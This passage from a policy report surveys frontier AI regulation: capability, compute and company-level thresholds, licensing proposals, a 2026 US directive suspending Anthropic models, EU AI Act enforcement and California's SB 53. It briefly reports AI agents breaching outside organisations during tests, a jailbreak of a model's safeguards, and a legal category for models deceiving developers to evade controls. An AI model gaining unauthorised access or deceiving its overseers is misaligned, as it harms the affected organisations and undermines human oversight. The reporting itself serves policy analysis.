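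A capability threshold also requires a scale, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no good one exists. Five extra points on a benchmark may be a small gain in capability at one end of the scale and a large one at the other, whereas each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature. This problem matters less for a threshold tied to a concrete task, such as completing a simulated attack, than for one tied to a general score.

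General scores can also hide a model's strength in a particular area. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involves images. A model could stay below a general threshold while being unusually good at something regulators worry about, such as finding security flaws.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan describes a November 2026 proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would reflect improvements in pretraining efficiency. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't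 depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could therefore make its model much more capable without crossing the limit.

Under a capability threshold, a model may have a dangerous ability if its safeguards are adequate. But anyone can download an open model's parameters, and users can often remove its safeguards. This is an argument for setting separate thresholds for open models. Respondents from the private sector tended to oppose this idea (−0.42), while others tended to support it (0.52).

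Capability tests also can't be run until a model exists, so they are a better basis for decisions about release than about security during training. A law can use both compute thresholds and capability tests, with compute determining who must test and the results determining which safeguards they need. This fits the experts' view that different thresholds should play different roles (1.13), but the compute threshold would have to be low enough to include efficient models.

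### Triggers based on the company

Regulators can also base a developer's duties on its size or spending. California's law already does this in part, since its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large training run can account for only a small share of a developer's compute spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the chips in the earlier example rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for activities that a threshold for individual models doesn't count, such as experiments, serving customers and running AI agents that do research.

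SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would base its duties mainly on spending. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. It would limit the share of their compute that these developers may use for such research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

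Deciding what counts as research is difficult because a team that builds a better coding agent for customers also gives the company's own researchers a better tool. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, so they would rather count too much than too little. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but a cap would then also restrict safety research.

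Company-level triggers also work poorly for smaller companies, where efficiency gains create the greatest danger. If a capability that needs 10^26 operations today needs only 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, companies that spend far less than $1 billion will be able to build it. A trigger based on company size would miss them, although it would cover every efficient model that a large company trains.

Outsiders may find company-level figures harder to check than the size of a single run. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. It plans to have independent evaluators verify such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what such checks involve. METR had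 extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. A regulator using such measures as a legal trigger would need its own right to see the records.

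## Licensing and government power to block a release

Under a licensing law, a developer whose model crosses a threshold needs official permission to proceed. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, before Washington turned against strict regulation. The idea returned in 2026, after Anthropic built a model unusually good at finding flaws in software.

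### How a licence would work

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a full American regime as one that licenses hardware, the creation of frontier models and their dissemination. A law could require separate permission for a developer's own use of a model, which falls between creation and dissemination.

A developer would apply for a licence when it planned a training run above a compute threshold, or when tests showed that a model had a listed ability. Before training, there would be no model to test, so the authority would have to judge the developer. It would ask how the developer would prevent theft, how it would isolate the model from the internet, and which test results would make it stop. Before internal use, the developer could add test results from the model itself. Requiring permission at this stage could matter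 a great deal, since OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a test. Before release, the evidence would also have to cover the safeguards, outsiders' attempts to break them, and the plan for detecting misuse.

A national authority would grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as limiting early access to selected customers. Other proposals would add UN certification of national licences or leave much of the work to an industry-run regulator.

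The law also has to settle whether a developer can release a model if the authority misses its deadline. Suppose the authority can properly examine 10 models a year and developers submit 20. Treating a missed deadline as approval would release 10 unexamined models each year, while treating it as refusal would make the queue grow by 10 a year.

The authority must be able to withdraw a licence, because people find new ways around a model's safeguards after release. Likely grounds are false information in the application, a breached condition or a newly discovered danger. Normally the developer would get notice and a hearing, but in an emergency the authority would suspend the licence first and hear the case later. Suspension works when the model runs on servers the developer controls, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

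A licence requires the developer to make its case before a model can go on the market. An after-the-fact power to restrict a model shifts the burden to the government, because the model stays on the market until the government finds a danger and issues an order.

### Proposals made in 2026

The broadest licensing proposal came in September from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would require developers to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Development of advanced AI would pause until the department issued its rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, adds that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and that offenders could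 spend up to 20 years in prison.

The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as matching human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Models already on sale arguably do that, so the ban could cover much more than its name suggests. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In March, Sanders had tried a less direct approach with a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. Gizmodo reported that the halt would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required government approval of AI systems before release.

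Several other proposals would let the government examine a model but not block its release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act as one such proposal, and contrasts it with President Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, under which testing is voluntary. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that would require developers to submit to evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

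| Measure | Before release | Can the government stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers submit plans and apply for final approval | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Secure AI Act | Developers give federal testers access | No |
| Framework with CAISI evaluation | CAISI evaluates the model | No, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline |
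| Executive Order 14409 | Developers may offer a model for testing up to 30 days ahead | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers build in ways to slow or shut down the model | No, but the government can order a shutdown after a deployed model causes catastrophic harm |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, is the clearest example of a power to act after a model's release. Companies that defy an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model, so the maximum daily fine is about 15 times what a company at that threshold earns from the model in a day. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI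 models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly.

### The case for licensing and the objections

Licensing makes most sense for irreversible harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that nobody can contain an open model after its release. An order to block it a week later would achieve little. Licensing also gives the developer, which knows most about the model, a reason to produce evidence about its safety. If the government has to prove danger instead, it must first get that evidence from a company with strong reason to withhold it. Casar adds that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

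Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. In aviation, for example, the US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people before authorities grounded it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had previewed the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing AI models, but that officials had largely left out open-source developers.

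Capture can also work in reverse, with politicians using licences to control companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The think tank often criticises the administration, but it accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict models. It wants Congress to combine that power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Those safeguards would expose favouritism towards one company more easily than they would expose rules that suit all the large ones.

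Delaying a release can also reduce safety, because security teams may have to wait for a model that would help them find flaws. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a sceptic of new regulation, accepts short delays for safety testing as a reasonable compromise. A legal deadline would keep delays short, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

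Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. Private testers could do the technical work and leave the decision to the authority. But private testers can be too lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky securities got top ratings. Lorica therefore prefers something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. The authority would still need enough experts of its own to notice a bad test.

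A threshold can exempt small developers, but developers of open models have a harder problem because they can't promise to monitor every user or switch the model off later, however large their budget. The Centre for Future Generations proposes basing how open a model can be on its demonstrated safety, so that low-risk models could still be fully open. NTIA earlier recommended a lighter approach, in which the US government monitors open models and keeps the option of restricting them.

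A US licensing requirement might also be challenged in court. It is an open question whether the First Amendment protects the development of language models, and courts presume that the government may not forbid speech in advance.

### When forecasters expect a government to block a release

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, experts and superforecasters estimated when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030.

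The event counts only if the US, the UK or the EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. A company's own decision to hold back a model doesn't qualify, and neither does an order against a model that is already public.

The forecasts for the three dates suggest that the panel thought a restriction less likely in the near term than at the end of the decade. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, the 25 percent forecast for that date implies a chance of about 11 percent a year from the time of the survey. If there has been no restriction by then, the 50 percent forecast for 2030 implies a one-in-three chance over the next two years (25 of the remaining 75 points), or about 18 percent a year. After 2030 the chance is about 16 percent a year. These figures are rough because they treat medians from many people as one person's forecast.

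Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the public as evidence that models had become dangerously capable. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls the decision a first. These forecasters named the EU's enforcement powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026, as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a late restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of state action, and that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a product but seldom regulate its publication.

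### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 9, the day before the survey closed, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

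The order relied on export controls. The Institute for Law & AI explains that, under those rules, showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The rules generally don't cover software that anyone may obtain and pass on, so they would have been little use against an open model. They are also poorly suited to safety, because a developer that could verify nationality might have complied while still serving all Americans, including any who planned a cyberattack.

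The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. If it is right, the directive removed a model from the market for something competing models could already do. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not weigh its reasoning against the company's tests.

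On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

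This resembles withdrawing and then renewing a licence with conditions attached, but without published criteria or a hearing beforehand. Anthropic supports giving government the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, and objected that this action did not meet that standard.

### Later restrictions and the LEAP rule

The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count because the models had already been out for three days. It said it would watch what happened to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which has since come closest to meeting the rule.

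On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, on cybersecurity grounds. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the strongest version, Sol, would be available only to customers the administration had approved. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. But the restriction was a request, and *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government doesn't approve companies' releases.

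The Center for American Progress argues that no such request could be truly voluntary two weeks after the action against Anthropic, which fairly describes the pressure on OpenAI. But the institute refers to a directive that restricts a release, and a request probably isn't one. It does not appear to have ruled on the case.

| Event in 2026 | Who restricted the model | Does it meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
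| April: Mythos Preview stays private | Anthropic | No, a company's choice |
| June 12: directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, by order | No, it came after release |
| June 26: limited launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Probably not, because it was a request |
| September: White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers | US government, by request | No, it concerned testers |
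| September: Gemini 4 Argon stays private | Google | No, a company's choice |

Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) and AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) report the two September cases. None of the five clearly meets the rule.

Both groups of forecasters were partly right. Those who expected late action were right that companies would keep restraining themselves and that a government might prefer to act after release. But the US government intervened even though Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with outside help. Those who expected early action were right that models' hacking skill would prompt it, although the US acted first, under an old law, before the EU's powers had taken effect.

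### What a dated probability adds

In early 2025 the RAND panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. This forecast may still prove correct, since Congress has passed no licensing law. But a low feasibility rating for licensing does not reflect the possibility that officials will block a model's release with a single letter.

The Institute for Law & AI anticipated this possibility in a memo written while President Biden's executive order was in force. It called new uses of export controls for AI oversight "likely in the near future" and avoided percentages so as not to give a false impression of confidence. The directive seems to bear out this forecast, but nobody can say whether it came soon enough, because "the near future" has no definite end.

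LEAP's forecast has dates, so anyone can check it against what happens. A single outcome won't show whether 25 percent by 2028 was a good estimate, but over many forecasts researchers can see whether events given a 25 percent chance happen about a quarter of the time. The dates also help agencies plan. An agency that needs two years to recruit model testers can't wait until 2030 to start if there is a one-in-four chance that it will have to judge a release by 2028.

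The precise wording makes the question narrow. The same directive would probably have counted if it had arrived on June 8, the day before the release, even though users would have lost access for much the same reasons. The forecast of 50 percent by 2030 is also not the probability of a licensing law. One emergency order would meet the rule without such a law, while Congress could create a licensing authority that never refused an application and so never met the rule. Legislators would need a separate forecast of whether a licensing bill could pass.

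## The EU AI Act and its enforcement: a European Policy Delphi

The US government restricted Fable 5 using export rules not written for AI models. The European Union has a law written specifically for AI, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, order changes to them and take them off the European market. Two years earlier, a panel of European experts concluded that the law's success would depend more on enforcement than on its wording. The first four months of enforcement partly support that view.

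### What the Act asks of developers

According to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*, the developer of any general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

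Article 55 adds heavier duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, has to comply with the Act in some other way.

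The safety chapter requires a company to write its own framework for assessing risk, including the level of risk it will accept. The company must also report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers. The Code therefore falls between regulation and self-regulation, because the law imposes the duty but the company sets much of the standard by which the AI Office will judge it.

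### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company at the Illinois law's revenue threshold, 3 percent of turnover is 15 times that law's maximum fine for a first violation.

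These powers apply wherever a developer is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on someone else's model, and for whistleblowers.

The EU AI Office has few staff to enforce the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the size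 of the safety unit. Outside scientists can fill some of the gap. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in June.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

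The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the summary of their training data. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' disclosures lacked detail or were missing. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

Two sets of incidents during testing presented a harder case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. OpenAI did file a serious-incident report, although Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report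 It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required one.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

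Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. Five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission has used only its mildest power in these two cases.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's research exemption. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that it puts testing outside the AI Office's reach, and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding this obstacle by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen maintains the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

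### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The part on AI mainly concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), rules for most high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. From December 2, 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.

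The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare explained while the package was still under negotiation. It gives more time to companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions. National authorities are largely responsible for supervising these companies, and they were already behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, a step due the previous August, 高 reports.

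### What the panel wanted and what it expected

Ojanen and colleagues surveyed their panel between April and June 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force. Of the 29 people who answered at least one of the two rounds, ten worked for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, nine were academics, seven worked for the Commission or the European Parliament, and three came from industry.

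In the first round, the experts rated statements about the future by how likely and how desirable they were. The table gives the average ratings for six developments that the panel, on balance, wanted.

| Development | Desirability (1–5) | Probability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance, through treaties or international bodies, by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions on AI, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
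| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| An AI Office with the power and resources to enforce the law within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach stays appropriate as general-purpose AI advances | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe restrictions on ever larger and more capable models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |

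Global governance had the widest gap between desirability and perceived likelihood. Of the 21 experts who rated its desirability, 18 (86 percent) called it desirable, but only 6 of 22 (27 percent) thought it likely. Severe restrictions on larger models had less support, with 48 percent of the experts calling them desirable and 14 percent considering them likely.

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the experts saw the most desirable policies as the least probable. That describes the first two rows of the table well, but not the whole table, because the experts rated severe restrictions as both the least probable development and the least desirable. They rated all six developments as less likely than desirable, but the size of each gap is hard to interpret because likelihood and desirability were rated on different scales.

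The experts' comments partly explain the pessimism. They thought geopolitical competition and talk of an "AI race" were bad for global cooperation, and they had little faith in the United Nations. In the second round, they rated the importance of cooperation through the UN system at 2.79, the lowest of five international forums, compared with 3.63 for cooperation on technical standards and 3.58 for agreements through bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. On severe restrictions, one expert pointed out that even the EU, which is unusually open to regulation, had settled for very basic safeguards on the largest open-source models. Another said safety was not a sufficient reason for restrictions and that concentrated power was the major risk.

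Eighteen of 22 experts also thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. One dissenter argued that regulation sets out the values a new technology has to meet, so it does not need to follow every technical change.

### Resources ranked above definitions

In the second round, eighteen experts rated how important six factors would be in keeping the EU's rules effective as AI changes, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

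| Way to keep the rules effective | Experts who called it important | Average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 15 of 18 | 4.44 |
| Updating the rules through secondary legislation | 14 of 18 | 3.94 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 11 of 18 | 3.61 |
| A risk-based approach | 11 of 18 | 3.61 |
| Developing standards with industry | 10 of 18 | 3.56 |
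| Regulatory sandboxes | 9 of 18 | 3.39 |

EU officials favour two ways to make laws last: technology-neutral definitions, which avoid naming particular techniques, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision before they have to comply fully. The panel gave money and staff higher priority, but rejected neither approach.

The experts' main reason was the EU's record with data protection. Several criticised the Commission for weak enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), citing what they saw as the authorities' failure to act on ChatGPT's apparent breaches. "We need very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise," one wrote.

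Some of the panel had an interest in rating resources as important. Those invited included officials in the Commission department that houses the AI Office, and five of the 19 people in the second round worked for the Commission or the Parliament. But these five cannot account for the result, because even if all of them rated resources as important, at least ten others did too, and only three people in the whole group did not.

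Eighty percent of the European panel disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One expert argued that competition makes self-regulation unsuitable, citing developers in Britain who had promised early access for safety tests but not provided it. The RAND panel ranked voluntary standards near the top, but it was considering what might work without action by Congress, whereas the EU was about to have a binding law.

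The loaded term "self-regulation" probably increased the disagreement. In the same round, ten of 18 experts called developing standards with industry important when the question did not use that term. The panel seems to have objected to leaving companies in charge rather than to standards themselves. The experts answered a year before the Code of Practice was finished, so the 80 percent figure does not measure their opinion of it.

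The experts' views on chips and computing power depended on the question. Fourteen of 19 said infrastructure and computing power was an important stage of an AI system's life for the EU to prioritise, and it had the highest average rating of the five stages (4.05). But only 11 agreed that the EU should proactively regulate infrastructure, computing power and chips "instead of merely focusing on the downstream use cases", while four were neutral and four disagreed. The 58 percent who agreed fell just below the study's lowest threshold for consensus.

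The experts saw computing power as a bottleneck that regulators could use, but one that would be hard to regulate in practice. Ojanen and colleagues add that rules based on computing power could quickly become obsolete if models need less of it, which is also a problem for the Act's compute threshold.

### Two rounds with partly different people

Ojanen and colleagues included seven new members in the second round and did not ask anyone to revise earlier answers. They chose this design partly because they had collected many comments and wanted to turn to specific policies.

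The choice makes sense for a Policy Delphi, but it limits what the two rounds can show together. For example, the study contrasts the experts' strong support in the second round for public infrastructure and stricter competition rules with their first-round prediction that governments would fall behind, but only 12 people answered both rounds.

Ojanen and colleagues found no systematic differences between the ratings of new and returning members. With groups of 7 and 12, they could have detected only a very large difference.

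The format of the questions affected the results too. Citizen participation had an average desirability of 4.14, yet it came last when the experts had to rank five priorities. Some experts found ranking hard because they valued several options equally, and the second round had no ranking questions. It also had no question about the likelihood of the six ways of keeping the rules effective. The nearest evidence is from the first round, where the panel rated a well-resourced AI Office the most likely of the six developments it wanted.

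### The panel's judgements against the record

Events so far, including the delays in the member states, support the panel's emphasis on resources. The duty to publish a summary of training data applied for a year while nobody could enforce it, and many developers did little or nothing to comply. The AI Office's small staff may also be slowing its work, but the two best-known cases could be moving slowly for legal reasons instead.

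Those cases are evidence against the panel's other conclusion, that the scope of the law matters less. If the research exemption covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, hiring more inspectors won't help, because the AI Office will have no breach to punish. Legislators would have to narrow the exemption instead. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question the cases raise is whether the exemption covers them.

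Some evidence also supports the panel's distrust of self-regulation. The AI Office had to use its formal powers because the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were not enough. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, warns that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. On the other hand, OpenAI may have reported an incident it had no legal duty to report.

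The experts did not foresee the subject of the first important cases. When they chose up to three prominent risks to democratic societies, 12 of 22 picked the concentration of power in AI companies and only five picked the safety and security of advanced systems. The question's focus on democracy may have lowered the number who picked safety and security. But again, only five listed too little emphasis on the safety of advanced models among the most important gaps in EU regulation. By October 2026 the Commission had convened its Scientific Panel for a special meeting on the loss of control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

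Ojanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the panel's doubts about severe restrictions on large models had proved correct. The American directive of June 2026 complicates that judgment, though it fell far short of a general limit on larger models. The panel's forecast was for "the next few years", with no end date.

The deadline for the forecast about global governance is the end of the decade. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Of all the forums, the panel had the least confidence in the UN.

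## California's disclosure law and a federal industry-run regulator

The EU's AI Office still depends heavily on what developers report about themselves, and two American instruments rely on developers even more. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow safety rules they write themselves. A federal plan would let AI companies write common rules and police one another under a government agency's supervision. How much either achieves depends on what developers disclose, who checks it and the penalty for a breach.

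### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires every developer above its compute threshold to publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, what they do when they find one and how they protect their models from theft. Their report on each model must also summarise the risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

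The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of the risks from this internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services, so state officials can learn about a danger before the public knows the model exists.

All this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping with a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Bias and harm to democracy, two of the four risks in the 2024 survey of 27 measures, fall outside this definition.

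Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services:

- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

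California's disclosure law covers near misses only when an AI system deceives its developer. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer may have no duty to report it. The law could therefore miss incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

Employees can reveal risks that a company does not disclose. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees who discover the same danger, such as engineers on product teams, have to rely on general employment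 law.

The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement in one, hides an incident or violates its own framework. A violation may also help private plaintiffs, because they can hold the company to the written promises in its published framework. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

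### The first year of SB 53

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. By that standard, the law succeeds if officials learn from it how to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California wants to avoid legislating blindly or too late, so it trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and expects public bodies to verify the companies' claims.

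The law's most visible results so far are the companies' own documents and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. What officials have learned about danger is less clear. Over the year, models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, but the best-known cases became public because companies chose to announce them. Incident reports to the state are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised summaries, so outsiders can't check the reports against known incidents to see whether companies are reporting everything they should.

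They also can't check whether a developer follows its framework. SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether outsiders took part in the assessment, but it doesn't require an audit or give the state the right to test a model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Ziosi concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people behind the report have ties to the system they assess. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

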